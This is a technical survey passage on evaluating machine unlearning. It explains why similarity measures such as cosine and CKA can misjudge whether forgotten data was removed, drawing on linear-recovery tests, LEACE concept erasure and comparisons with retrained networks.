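Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first reduces each centred matrix to its directions of greatest variance, usually enough of them to explain 99% of the total. It then finds a weighted sum of one network's directions and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible across the pictures. It finds further pairs in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations of all the pairs. In the four-picture example, the original network keeps two directions and the unlearned network has only one left. That one matches perfectly, and the average is taken over the smaller number of directions, so SVCCA is 1. A method that completely deleted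 a direction and did nothing else would therefore get the same score as one that changed nothing.

In the middle four columns of the table, "yes" means that transforming one network in the way the column describes leaves the measure's score unchanged. The classifications follow Kornblith and colleagues and Klabunde and colleagues.

| Measure | Reordered units | Rotation | Uniform scaling | General linear map | Gives a value per record |
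|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Procrustes distance | yes | yes | only if normalised first | no | no |
| Aligned cosine | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | yes | only if the kept subspace stays the same | no |

An invertible linear map can stretch some directions and squeeze others. The next layer can undo such a map, which is an argument for ignoring it. But Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure that ignores all such maps gives the same result for every full-rank representation with at least as many units as there are records. With 100 forgotten records and 512 units, plain canonical correlation would give almost any two networks a perfect similarity score. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar if neither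 contains information about the input that the other lacks, so any reversible transformation of the activations, linear or not, counts as no change.

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was the one at the same depth. Linear CKA matched the correct layers 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best version of SVCCA. On transformers the gap largely disappeared, and every measure did clearly better than chance.

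### How CKA can mislead

These results made CKA popular, including in unlearning. Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, chose it for its robustness to random initialisation, rotation and scale. Their Representation Unlearning Score is the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and a retention score. When no retrained network is available, the forgetting score is 1 minus the CKA between the unlearned and original networks on the forget set. It is therefore highest when the features change as much as possible, but retraining does not change them that much. *Erase at the Core* reports a CKA of about 0.86 between a retrained ResNet-50 and the original. A network with that value on the forget set could score at most 0.24 out of 1 overall, even with perfect retention.

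CKA also has faults of its own, beginning with its sensitivity to a few distant points. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, consider a set of centred representations in which a fraction ρ stays put and the rest moves a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the old and new versions approaches

[ρ/(1 − ρ)] · [‖mean of the fixed part‖² / mean of ‖x‖²] · √d,

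where d is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many directions the data really use. It equals (Σλ)²/Σλ², with λ the variances along the principal components (the perpendicular directions of greatest variance).

The formula applies to a fully collapsed ten-class classifier in which only the airplanes move. After centring, moving the airplanes is equivalent to holding them still and moving everything else the other way, so ρ is 0.1. The middle factor is 1 because the class means are equally long, and √d is 3 because the variance is spread evenly over nine directions. CKA therefore falls towards (1/9)·3 = 1/3, although nine tenths of the pictures have not moved. If a single picture out of 50,000 moves far enough, CKA falls almost to zero.

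Davari and colleagues confirmed the effect on a nine-layer CIFAR-10 network. They shifted one class's representations in a direction that did not cross the boundaries of a linear classifier. CKA between the original and shifted representations fell close to 0, but the classifier still had over 90% accuracy on both. They also trained a network to produce chosen CKA values while keeping its outputs. Its accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.5% or 85.4% when they pushed the similarity between all its layers up or down. An unlearning method that trains directly against CKA could presumably lower the score with similarly little loss of accuracy.

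CKA can also miss large changes, because it gives most weight to the directions with the greatest variance. In the four-picture example, losing the second unit lowered CKA by only 0.03. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested this problem on the language model BERT. They deleted principal components from the last layer, starting with the smallest, until the distance from the intact layer exceeded the distance between two networks trained from different seeds. CKA distance passed this threshold only after 97% of the components had been deleted. By then, a linear probe's accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Procrustes distance passed the threshold after about 85% of the components had been deleted, when the probe's accuracy was 70%.

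Ding and colleagues trace the difference to how the two measures treat singular values. If two representations differ only in these values, the squared Procrustes distance sums their squared differences, whereas CKA multiplies their squares together, so the largest values dominate. *AttnDiff* (2026) shows that CKA responds little to small changes. If the centred matrix of inner products changes by a relative amount ε, CKA falls by at most 2ε², so a 10% change lowers CKA by no more than 0.02.

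On the language tasks, CKA tracked probe accuracy across layers of different depth slightly more closely than Procrustes did. Neither measure predicted well how 100 image classifiers trained from different seeds would perform on corrupted images, with average rank correlations of 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026), two other measures computed on data were better than linear CKA at predicting test accuracy after a layer's weights were reset.

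*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) relates CKA to the information that a linear readout can decode from a representation. One can assign a random target number to every picture and fit a linear readout to those targets in each network, with a penalty on large weights. Linear CKA is the average agreement between the two networks' readouts over all such assignments, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Unlearning usually concerns one assignment, such as airplane or not airplane, and a high average is weak evidence of agreement on that one. In the four-picture example, the second network's readout for telling C from D is zero, so the agreement on that task is zero, yet CKA is still 0.97.

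Harvey and colleagues' framework also allows a comparison on one chosen task, which seems better suited to unlearning than the average over tasks. They prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees similar readouts on average, but the reverse holds only when the participation ratio is low, as it would be in a collapsed classifier.

There are three further problems for anyone who wants to use CKA on a forget set:

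- **Small samples.** *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns that standard CKA drifts towards 1 as the number of units grows relative to the number of records, even for unrelated data. For two tables of independent normal draws with 512 columns, it averages about 0.84 with 100 rows and 0.09 with 5,000. A debiased version corrects this.
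- **Centring.** CKA on airplanes alone subtracts each network's own airplane mean so, like a cosine centred in that way, it misses a shift of the whole class.
- **Irrelevant variance.** *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding enough unrelated noise to one of two identical representations drives CKA down to the order of √(k/P), where k is the number of directions the signal uses and P the number of data points. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that networks computing the same function can have a CKA close to zero. Copying one unit many times and dividing its outgoing weight among the copies is enough, if the layer has many features. Enlarging one unit's scale has the same effect, so CKA does not escape the problem of arbitrary scales.

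### Early and late layers in vision transformers

Zhao and colleagues used CKA to see where in a network unlearning takes effect. They studied vision transformers, which split an image into patches and combine information across them. The original networks were pretrained on ImageNet-1K and then trained on CIFAR-100. The forget set contained 3,000 individual images, 1,000 each with low, medium and high estimated memorisation. For two architectures, ViT-Small and Swin-Tiny, they compared the original, retrained and unlearned networks layer by layer, using fine-tuning and NegGrad+ as the unlearning methods.

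The early layers were highly similar in every comparison. The larger differences appeared in the later blocks and the final normalisation layer, abruptly in ViT-Small and in stages in Swin-Tiny. Retraining therefore changed the early layers about as little as unlearning did, so a before-and-after score close to 1 in those layers is not a sign that unlearning failed.

It is less clear that the early layers hold nothing specific to the forgotten pictures. All the networks shared their pretrained weights, and the forget set was only 6% of the training data, so large differences in the early layers would have been surprising. High CKA in early layers is also weak evidence of shared learning. Davari and colleagues found fairly high early-layer CKA among a network trained normally on CIFAR-10, one trained on random labels and an untrained one, although their filters looked very different. But Kornblith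 and colleagues found much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks, so the result may depend on the architecture.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the unlearned network's representations were not necessarily closer to the retrained network's than the original's had been, although its behaviour was closer. To score behaviour, they subtract the accuracy gap to the retrained network from 1 for each of the forget set, the retain set and test pictures, then multiply the three results. On ViT-Small this score was 0.62 for the original network and 0.89 after plain NegGrad+. They conclude that successful unlearning need not reproduce the internal representations of retraining, which is reasonable only if success means matching accuracy rather than representations.

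### Measuring single records

CKA is of little use when a deletion request covers only a few records. It is undefined for a single record, because centring sets that record's features to zero. For two distinct records it is always 1, because each network provides only one difference between records to compare. Adding retained records gives a usable number, but it mostly reflects those retained records.

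Cosine similarity gives each forgotten record its own value, and its average is less sensitive to outliers than CKA. One picture among 5,000 can shift the mean cosine by at most 2/5,000, however far its representation moves, but could badly distort a CKA score. In Zhao and colleagues' plots of individual pictures, the forgotten pictures had moved out of the centre of their class's cluster after NegGrad+, while the retained ones mostly stayed. A single CKA value for the layer cannot show this pattern.

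Cosine similarity between an original and an unlearned network depends on their coordinates matching, but a researcher can check whether they do. The researcher fits Q on one half of the retain set and computes the cosine on the other half with and without this alignment. If alignment raises the average from 0.96 to 0.97, the coordinates still correspond and the raw score is usable. If it raises the average from 0.70 to 0.95, most of the apparent change was a rearrangement of the same features, and the aligned cosine is the one to report.

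## Why change and removal come apart

A low cosine similarity between features before and after unlearning supports a claim of erasure only if the features that change are also the ones that disappear. This condition can fail because an unlearning method can rotate every feature vector by a large angle without removing any information, or delete the information while barely changing the vectors.

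### Changes that a new classifier can undo

Suppose unlearning multiplies every representation by an invertible matrix A, so that h′ = Ah. A linear classifier on the original representation computes a score w · h + b. Now take the weight vector w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw. On the new representation it gives

w′ · h′ + b = wᵀA⁻¹Ah + b = w · h + b,

which is the same score for every picture. The argument also runs in reverse, with w = Aᵀw′. Every linear classifier on one representation therefore has an exact equivalent on the other, and the best accuracy such a classifier can reach, on airplanes or anything else, stays the same. Nonlinear classifiers lose nothing either, because they can start by multiplying by A⁻¹.

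A 90-degree rotation of the features, for example, splits the coordinates into pairs and replaces each pair (a, b) with (−b, a). Each pair contributes −ab + ab = 0 to the dot product of the old and new feature vectors, so their cosine similarity is 0 for every picture. Yet the rotation preserves the vectors' lengths and the angles between different pictures' vectors. A rectified layer cannot produce this exact rotation, but many transformer layers could.

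Adding a constant vector c to every airplane's representation has a similar effect. A linear classifier w · x + b that separated jets from biplanes still works if b is replaced with b − w · c. If the original vectors have length 1 and c is perpendicular to them with length 10, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 1/√101, or about 0.10. The airplanes may even be easier to find than before, because they are now far from everything else. Some unlearning methods for language models push hidden states in a fixed direction, which may cause this kind of change.

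In both cases the network may stop predicting "airplane" because its own head is still fitted to the old features. A new head trained on the changed features can still recover the information.

The equivalence is exact only if the new classifier can use weights of any size. If A shrinks one coordinate to a hundredth of its former range, the equivalent classifier needs a weight a hundred times larger on that coordinate. A probe that penalises large weights or trains only briefly may not learn a weight that large, so it can fail even when the information has been shrunk rather than removed.

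### Feature Mapping Recovery

Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *OPC*, tested how far a linear map can reverse real unlearning methods. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house-number digits, and removed three of the ten classes in each. Their test, Feature Mapping Recovery, looks for the matrix W that minimises

Σ ‖h_o(x) − W h_u(x)‖²,

where the sum runs over a small validation set that contains none of the forget set. Solving for W took about six seconds. They then multiplied each forgotten picture's unlearned representation by W, passed the result to the original network's head and counted the correct answers. If unlearning had multiplied every representation by an invertible A, W would come out as A⁻¹ and the recovery would be complete.

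The validation set must have included other pictures of the forgotten classes, because Jung and colleagues also used it to train new heads that recognised those classes. Whoever runs the test also needs the original network, so the test is more useful to an auditor who has both networks than as a model of an outsider's attack.

The table gives the results for 11 existing methods and for Jung and colleagues' own method, One-Point Contraction. It also gives the CKA between each network and the original on the forget set. Four of the existing methods have not appeared earlier in this report. Boundary Expanding moves the forgotten pictures into an extra class. Noisy gradient descent fine-tunes the network with random noise added to each update. EU-k retrains the last k layers from scratch on the retain set, while CF-k only fine-tunes them. Jung and colleagues set k to 3.

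| Network | CIFAR-10: CKA with original | CIFAR-10: recovered accuracy | SVHN: CKA with original | SVHN: recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 99.4% | 1.00 | 99.5% |
| Retrained | 0.54 | 70.3% | 0.39 | 88.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.63 | 86.6% | 0.92 | 99.4% |
| Random labels | 0.77 | 94.4% | 0.26 | 92.2% |
| Boundary Expanding | 0.90 | 99.4% | 0.39 | 99.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 90.6% | 0.64 | 94.8% |
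| Noisy gradient descent | 0.63 | 89.8% | 0.61 | 94.1% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.62 | 87.5% | 0.76 | 94.1% |
| EU-k | 0.67 | 96.4% | 0.53 | 96.0% |
| CF-k | 0.69 | 98.7% | 0.65 | 99.2% |
| SalUn | 0.65 | 96.1% | 0.40 | 92.5% |
| SCRUB | 0.78 | 89.4% | 0.44 | 91.6% |
| Bad Teacher | 0.70 | 99.3% | 0.18 | 94.8% |
| One-Point Contraction | 0.10 | 45.0% | 0.02 | 51.3% |

Before recovery, almost all unlearned networks classified between 0% and 2% of the forget set correctly. The exceptions were Bad Teacher, at 8.6% on both datasets, and gradient ascent on SVHN, at 73.2%. Excluding One-Point Contraction, the linear map brought every unlearned network back to within 13 percentage points of the original network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and within 8 on SVHN.

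Bad Teacher on SVHN is the clearest case of change without removal. Its CKA with the original model was only 0.18, yet the map recovered 94.8% of the forgotten pictures. Boundary Expanding and retraining both had a CKA of 0.39, but the map recovered 99.4% after Boundary Expanding and 88.4% after retraining. Across the 11 existing methods on SVHN, the correlation between CKA and recovered accuracy is about 0.44. It drops to 0.22 without gradient ascent, which had hardly unlearned anything.

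Jung and colleagues did not report cosines, and a low CKA does not guarantee a low cosine, because CKA subtracts the shared mean, which can keep the cosine high. But CKA did not track what the map could recover, even though it ignores rotations. The cosine changes under rotation, so there is little reason to expect it to track recovery better.

Similarity also fell on the retain set, which neither method was meant to erase. On SVHN, the CKA between the original and unlearned networks' features for the retained images was 0.56 for Bad Teacher and 0.58 for One-Point Contraction, but both unlearned networks still classified more than 99% of those images correctly. Someone who saw only the similarity scores might have concluded that both methods had erased much of the retained classes.

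The results for the retrained networks limit what Feature Mapping Recovery can show. Those networks never trained on the three classes, so their 70.3% and 88.4% cannot come from leftover traces. These figures reflect transfer from the retained classes, which is also how Gao and colleagues explain their probe results. The excess over the retrained network's figure is therefore a better measure of what unlearning left behind. On CIFAR-10 this excess ranges from 16 points for gradient ascent to 29 for Boundary Expanding. On SVHN it is only 3 or 4 points for SCRUB, random labels and SalUn, so the evidence that these methods forget superficially is much weaker there.

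A successful recovery also does not prove that unlearning applied an invertible map to all 512 coordinates. In a classifier close to neural collapse, the ten class means span nine directions, and the original head uses little else. W can therefore restore those nine without reversing the changes to the other directions, which may have held traces of individual pictures.

Jung and colleagues repeated the test with a vision transformer on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, after removing a tenth of the classes. Random labels changed the forgotten features more than fine-tuning did, leaving a CKA with the original of 0.62 against 0.78. But the map recovered more from the random-label network, 92.3% against 80.5%. Ranking the two methods by how much they changed the features would therefore have misjudged which one removed more.

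### One-Point Contraction

Jung and colleagues set a stricter goal than matching a retrained network. They want the forgotten pictures' features to carry no information about those pictures at all. One-Point Contraction tries to achieve this by moving all of these features towards a single point, the origin. It minimises the sum of two terms:

(average classification loss on the retain set) + (average length of the class-score vector on the forget set).

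They chose the origin because networks tend to produce short feature vectors for unfamiliar inputs. Their retrained networks did the same for classes left out of training.

They also proved that short score vectors force uncertain predictions. If the vector of C class scores has length at most r, the entropy of the predicted probabilities is greater than

log(1 + (C − 1) exp(−r√(C/(C − 1)))).

Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread across the C classes, and its maximum is log C. With ten classes and r = 1, the maximum is 2.30 and the lower bound is 1.42. The exact minimum entropy, which also has a formula, is 2.22, and no class can receive a probability above 24%.

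The theorem concerns the network's own predictions and does not limit what a new classifier could recover from the representations. Multiplying every forgotten representation by 0.01 would make the scores tiny, but the scaling is invertible, so a new classifier could undo it with larger weights. Contracting the representations removes information only if it also destroys the differences between forgotten pictures.

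In the experiments it destroyed many of them. The map recovered 45.0% on CIFAR-10 and 51.3% on SVHN, well below the retrained networks' figures. When Jung and colleagues instead trained a new head on the CIFAR-10 features, it classified 99.2% of the retained pictures correctly but only 33.333% of the forget set, the score it would get by assigning every forgotten picture to the same one of the three forgotten classes. The head apparently could not tell airplanes from cars or birds, but it could tell that a picture belonged to one of the forgotten classes, because the forgotten pictures had all been gathered at one point.

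Cosine is a poor measure of this method because it ignores length, which the method changes. Suppose a picture's representation was (3, 0) and contraction takes it to (0.03, 0). The cosine is 1. If training leaves a small residue in the second coordinate, so that the result is (0.03, 0.03), the cosine is 0.71. With a larger residue, (0.03, 0.3), it is 0.10. The vector has shrunk to about a tenth of its length or less in all three cases, and the score depends almost entirely on the residue. CKA also ignores overall scale, so the values of 0.10 and 0.02 in the table show that contraction did more than shrink the features evenly. The low recovered accuracy is much better evidence of deep forgetting than the low similarity, which Jung and colleagues call direct evidence. Bad Teacher's similarity was also low, at 0.18, but its recovery was nearly full.

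### Deleting one direction

The opposite failure is removal that barely changes the score. Let v be a vector of length 1, and delete its component from a representation, so that h′ = h − (v · h)v. What remains is perpendicular to v, which makes h · h′ equal to ‖h′‖². The cosine is therefore

‖h′‖² / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖) = ‖h′‖ / ‖h‖ = √(1 − p),

where p = (v · h)² / ‖h‖² is the share of the squared length that lay along v. If v carried 2% of the squared length, the cosine is √0.98, or about 0.99, which corresponds to a turn of 8 degrees. If v was the only direction that set airplanes apart, that small turn removed the whole distinction. For the score to fall to 0.5, the deleted direction would have to carry three quarters of the squared length.

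Real networks usually spread a concept over several correlated directions. Deleting one trained classifier's direction from the representation often leaves enough information for a second classifier to detect the concept. An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), therefore trains a classifier, deletes its direction and repeats the process, sometimes dozens of times. This can remove much of the representation along with the concept.

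### The smallest edit that hides a concept

*LEACE* (2023) derives the smallest change to a representation that prevents every linear classifier from detecting a given concept in it. Its central theorem is that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean representation.

One half of the proof uses the convexity of the usual training losses. For a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss over a class is at least as large as its loss at the class mean. If all the class means are equal, the classifier gives the same output at each of them, and a constant guess can match that output, so no linear classifier does better than the best constant guess. The other half shows that if the means differ, some linear classifier does better. Starting from the best constant guess, moving the weights slightly towards the difference in means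 lowers the cross-entropy loss.

To erase a concept from linear classifiers, it is therefore enough to make the means equal. The method LEACE does so with the smallest average squared change that any linear map plus a constant can achieve. It whitens the representations, finds the directions that correlate with the concept, converts that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it. For a yes-or-no concept, such as airplane or not, the formula reduces to

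r(x) = x − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d],

where x is now a representation, μ the overall mean, Σ the covariance matrix and d the difference between the two class means. Every representation slides along the line that joins the two means, and no other direction changes.

A two-coordinate example shows why the edit can be so small. Suppose both coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the class means differ only in the first coordinate. Setting the first coordinate to 0 makes the class means equal, with an average squared change of 1. LEACE instead replaces the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second, which is 0.9 times the second. This also makes the class means equal, because the second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, but the average squared change is only 0.19.

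One experiment in *LEACE* removed gender from the last layer of the language model BERT's representations of short biographies. LEACE was the only one of the three methods tested that reduced a gender classifier to chance with a small edit. A new classifier for the person's profession still reached 78.1% on the edited representations, compared with 79.3% on the originals. In another experiment, LEACE removed part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on) by deleting 17 dimensions from a layer. INLP changed the layer more, deleting 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, but a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common tag.

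Another experiment applied LEACE to the input of every layer in LLaMA 7B, again targeting parts of speech. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, but it stayed at 0.69 when the same number of randomly chosen directions was deleted instead. An edit's effect on prediction error evidently depends far more on which directions it removes than on how many.

### What nonlinear readers may still find

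Giving the forgotten class the same mean as the rest of the data defeats only linear classifiers. In a fully collapsed ten-class network whose centred class means have length 1, deleting the direction of the airplane mean puts every airplane exactly at the overall mean, with the other nine classes around it at a distance of 0.99. No linear classifier can separate the airplanes from the rest, but a classifier that uses distance from the centre finds all of them. If the overall mean has length 2 and is perpendicular to the class means, the airplanes' before-and-after cosine is 0.89, higher than the 0.78 it would be if unlearning had moved them onto the birds.

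A ten-way linear probe would also identify the airplanes. It can give "airplane" a constant, moderate score and each other class a high score near its own mean. At the centre, every other score is low, so the "airplane" score is the highest. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the labels for which the means are equal, here airplane and not airplane. Preventing the ten-way probe from distinguishing any classes at all would require all ten means to coincide, which would also destroy the nine classes that the network should keep.

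In its simplest version, Le and colleagues' unlearning method, POUR, makes this deletion, using the head's weight vector for the forgotten class as the direction. They prove that the retained class means keep their symmetric arrangement. However, in the idealised case, the score they propose for use without a retrained network would barely reflect the deletion. All airplane features lose nearly the same component, so the CKA between the original and edited features, measured on airplanes alone, stays close to 1.

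*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out another gap, which appears when the reader ranks examples instead of classifying them. Suppose every picture in group A scores 0, while three quarters of group B score 1 and the rest score −3. Both groups average 0, but a random picture from B outranks one from A three times out of four, compared with half the time for an uninformative score.

An eraser probably cannot block every nonlinear reader without destroying useful information. *LEACE* conjectures that doing so is infeasible without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, and notes that erasers built for one family of nonlinear readers have not worked well against others. In the worst case, the information could be encrypted in the representation, and no practical test would find it. "Information absent" therefore always means that some stated class of readers cannot recover it.

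### Features that occupy little variance

The size of a feature in the representation is also a poor guide to how much the network relies on it. In an experiment from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a small network learned to report two yes-or-no properties of its input, an easy one that was a linear function of the input and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly, and its last layer read both out in the same way. Yet the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the penultimate layer and the hard one for only about 5%, as Lampinen, Chan and colleagues explain in *Representation biases* (2025).

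If an unlearning method deleted one of these properties and kept everything else, the cosine similarity between the centred representations before and after would be roughly 0.97 (√0.95) for the hard property and 0.71 (√0.5) for the easy one. In both cases, the network would have completely lost one ability. Without centring, the shared mean would push both scores closer to 1.

The same bias can affect comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues describe tests with representational similarity analysis, which, like CKA, compares networks by how similarly each one represents different inputs. A network trained on both properties looked very similar to one trained on only the easy property, and very different from one trained on only the hard property. Networks trained on several hard tasks even resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks, although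 all the hard-task networks solved the same problems.

Part of the cause is that networks tend to learn simple features first, and those then take up more of the representation. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest seems to arise because a nonlinear function can be computed in many ways, which spreads its variance over more directions. Features common in the training data also account for more variance than rare ones.

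This matters for unlearning because the details most important for privacy are often rare, such as an odd picture the network memorised. If the bias extends to them, a method could remove such a detail completely and hardly change the cosine, while another could lower the cosine much more by disturbing a common, simple feature and still leave the memorised detail in place. These experiments used small networks and artificial data, but Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in convolutional networks and transformers.

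### Deleting one record from a large class

In record unlearning, a high similarity score may be the correct result, as Triantafillou and colleagues' point about typical examples implies. In a classifier that stores the mean of each class and picks the nearest, removing one of 5,000 airplane pictures moves the airplane mean by only 1/4,999 of the distance between that picture and the original mean. A neural network's representation of the removed picture should also barely change unless the network had memorised the picture.

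Jung and colleagues' results fit this even when many records are removed at once. They removed a random 10% of the training pictures and retrained the network. On CIFAR-10, the retrained network classified 90.8% of the removed pictures correctly, almost the same as its 90.5% on test pictures. Its CKA with the original network was 0.73 on the removed pictures and 0.78 on the retained ones. On SVHN, the two values were 0.87 and 0.90. Most of the distance from 1 therefore came from retraining and would have appeared even if no pictures had been removed.

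A method that does nothing also gets a high score. In the same CIFAR-10 test, gradient ascent had a CKA of 1.00 and left accuracy on the forget set almost unchanged, at 99.3%. A reader can't distinguish this result from a correct deletion of ordinary records by the score alone.

A low similarity score can even indicate a mistake. When One-Point Contraction removed individual SVHN records, CKA on them fell to 0.18 and accuracy to 7.5%. A network retrained without those records still classified 92.9% of them correctly. Jung and colleagues count the lower accuracy as stronger forgetting, but if the aim is to undo the records' influence, the method went much too far.

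### Four combinations of score and information

The ordinary reading of the score is correct when the features do not change and still hold the information, as happens when a method changes only the head. *FG-OrIU* (2026), which deals with unlearning requests that arrive one after another, uses such a method as a trivial baseline. The baseline sets the head's weights for the forgotten classes to zero, and a newly trained head easily recovers those classes.

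General damage to the network, rather than targeted removal, may explain why features change and information disappears. Yong and colleagues found such damage with UNSIR, a method that first impairs the network with noise and then repairs it. A linear probe on the resulting features correctly classified only 23.91% of the retained pictures, compared with 98.26% for a retrained network. It correctly classified more of the airplanes (54.18%), which UNSIR was supposed to remove.

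The table gives one example of each combination for the airplane case. The score misleads in the top right and bottom left cells.

| | Information about airplanes present | Information about airplanes absent |
|---|---|---|
| **High score** | The method sets the head's airplane weights to zero. The features do not move, and the cosine is 1. | The method deletes the one direction that separates airplanes from other pictures, which carries 2% of the squared length. The cosine is 0.99, and no linear airplane-or-not classifier beats a constant guess. |
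| **Low score** | The method rotates every representation by 90 degrees. The cosine is 0, and every linear classifier has an exact equivalent. | The method gives each airplane the representation of a randomly chosen retained picture. The cosine falls to the level of mismatched pictures, and no reader can pick out the airplanes. |

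## Judging the change against retrained networks

How much unlearning should change the features depends on where retraining would have put them. In Qin and colleagues' record-unlearning test on CIFAR-10, a network retrained without the forgotten records had a feature distance of 1.21 from the original network on the forget set. SCRUB (0.78) and gradient ascent (0.19) both changed these features less. The retrained network's distance was even larger on the retain set (1.65), although it had trained on all of those images. Most of its distance from the original evidently came from training again rather than from leaving data out.

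When the forget set was a whole class, the retrained network's distance from the original was 1.92 on both the forget set and the retain set. On the forgotten class, gradient ascent moved the network much further than this (3.45), and fine-tuning moved it less (0.89). Someone looking only at distance from the original would rank gradient ascent as the more thorough method and miss that it had overshot.

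*AI Engram* (2026) plots each unlearned network's CKA with the original network against its CKA with a retrained network, and treats low similarity to the original and high similarity to the retrained network as ideal. That target suits a forgotten class, but on the retain set the original and retrained networks may be nearly alike, in which case no network can be similar to one and dissimilar to the other. A safer target is the similarity that retrained networks have to the original.

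### A change that the head cannot detect

A network can match a retrained network's outputs without matching its features, as Yong and colleagues prove by construction. Suppose the head computes Wh, where h is a picture's representation and W has one row per class. With ten classes and 512 coordinates, at least 502 independent directions z satisfy Wz = 0. If one such vector z₀ is added to a retrained network's representation of every forgotten picture, and the other pictures' representations are left alone, every output on the training data stays the same because W(h + z₀) = Wh.

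For example, suppose the head gives the third coordinate zero weight, and the retrained network represents an airplane as (2,1,0). An unlearned network that represents it as (2,1,5) produces the same class scores, but the cosine between the two vectors is only 0.41. If every airplane has a 5 in that coordinate and every other picture has a 0, a new classifier can use it to identify all the airplanes. The proof shows only that such networks can exist, and experiments are needed to determine whether real unlearning methods produce them.

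### Comparing the directions of two changes

In their experiments, Yong and colleagues compute the cosine between the mean shift produced by unlearning and the mean shift produced by retraining, rather than the before-and-after cosine. To get each mean shift, they average the new network's representations over a set of pictures and subtract the original network's average over the same pictures.

Suppose the mean airplane representation is (3,1,1) in the original network, (1,3,1) after retraining and (1,1,3) after unlearning. The before-and-after cosine is 7/11, or about 0.64, for both retraining and unlearning. But retraining shifts the mean by (−2,2,0) and unlearning shifts it by (−2,0,2), and the cosine between these shifts is 0.5. Comparing the shifts therefore shows a difference in direction that can't be seen from the before-and-after cosine.

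A high cosine between the two shifts can be misleading because both start at the same point. Suppose the original airplane mean is a vector o, and retraining moves it to a perpendicular vector r of equal length. A method that sets the airplane mean to zero has the shift −o, whose cosine with r − o is 1/√2, or 0.71. The method would score well for moving the mean away from o, even though none of that movement is in the direction of r.

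The retain set has a different baseline. Retraining should hardly change how a network represents ships, apart from random variation between training runs. If the original and two retrained networks each deviate from a common mean by unrelated random vectors of equal length, the shifts from the original to each retrained network have a cosine of 0.5, because both include the original's deviation. Yong and colleagues' retrained networks averaged 0.543, so their shifts on the retain set may be mostly this random variation. There is no reason to expect an unlearning method to undo the original network's random deviation, and a small, harmless shift would have a cosine near 0 with the retraining shift. A low cosine on the retain set is therefore weak evidence of failure unless the shift is also large.

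### Ten retrained networks as a yardstick

Yong and colleagues measured how much their ten retrained networks differed from one another. They drew ten networks from this group with replacement 10,000 times, each time computing an interval from the pairs and checking whether an unlearned network's value fell outside it. They treated a rate of at least 95% outside the interval as a detected mismatch, a rate of at most 5% as no sign of a mismatch, and anything in between as inconclusive.

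The test covered six measures: CKA and shift cosine, each on the forget and retain sets, and two further CKA scores on parts of the airplane representation. One additional retrained network served as a check. It showed no mismatch on five measures and was inconclusive on the sixth, shift cosine on the airplane forget set, where it fell outside 18% of the intervals.

The table gives the main measurements for the airplane case. Boundary Shrink moves the decision boundary so that forgotten pictures fall into other classes. POUR-P deletes one direction from the penultimate layer, and POUR-D also trains the feature extractor. Membership inference is an attempt to tell whether a record was in the training data, and Yong and colleagues treat a lower score as a sign of stronger forgetting.

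| Network | Membership inference | Airplanes a probe recovers | CKA with retrained, airplanes | CKA with retrained, retain set | Shift cosine, airplanes | Shift cosine, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.1% | 98.20% | 0.580 | 0.916 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Retrained | 26.3% | 45.14% | 0.800 | 0.926 | 0.956 | 0.543 |
| SCRUB | 40.2% | 46.02% | 0.517 | 0.819 | 0.925 | −0.280 |
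| Boundary Shrink | 22.1% | 49.38% | 0.443 | 0.750 | 0.884 | −0.281 |
| UNSIR | 20.1% | 54.18% | 0.017 | 0.044 | 0.703 | 0.144 |
| Amnesiac | 4.2% | 74.68% | 0.087 | 0.786 | 0.767 | 0.278 |
| SSD | 4.9% | 70.24% | 0.603 | 0.897 | 0.884 | −0.336 |
| POUR-P | 10.8% | 83.38% | 0.627 | 0.915 | 0.816 | 0.401 |
| POUR-D | 11.0% | 70.24% | 0.630 | 0.891 | 0.849 | 0.064 |

All the unlearning methods except Boundary Shrink reduced forget accuracy to 0.02% or less. But the test detected a mismatch for every method on every measure, apart from two inconclusive results for POUR-P on the retain set. For CKA on airplanes, the retrained networks' interval was 0.777 to 0.836, and the best unlearned network reached 0.630. On the retain set, the interval was 0.914 to 0.936, which includes the original network's 0.916. By that measure, the original network already represented the retained pictures much as retrained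 networks do, and every method either left the similarity almost unchanged or reduced it.

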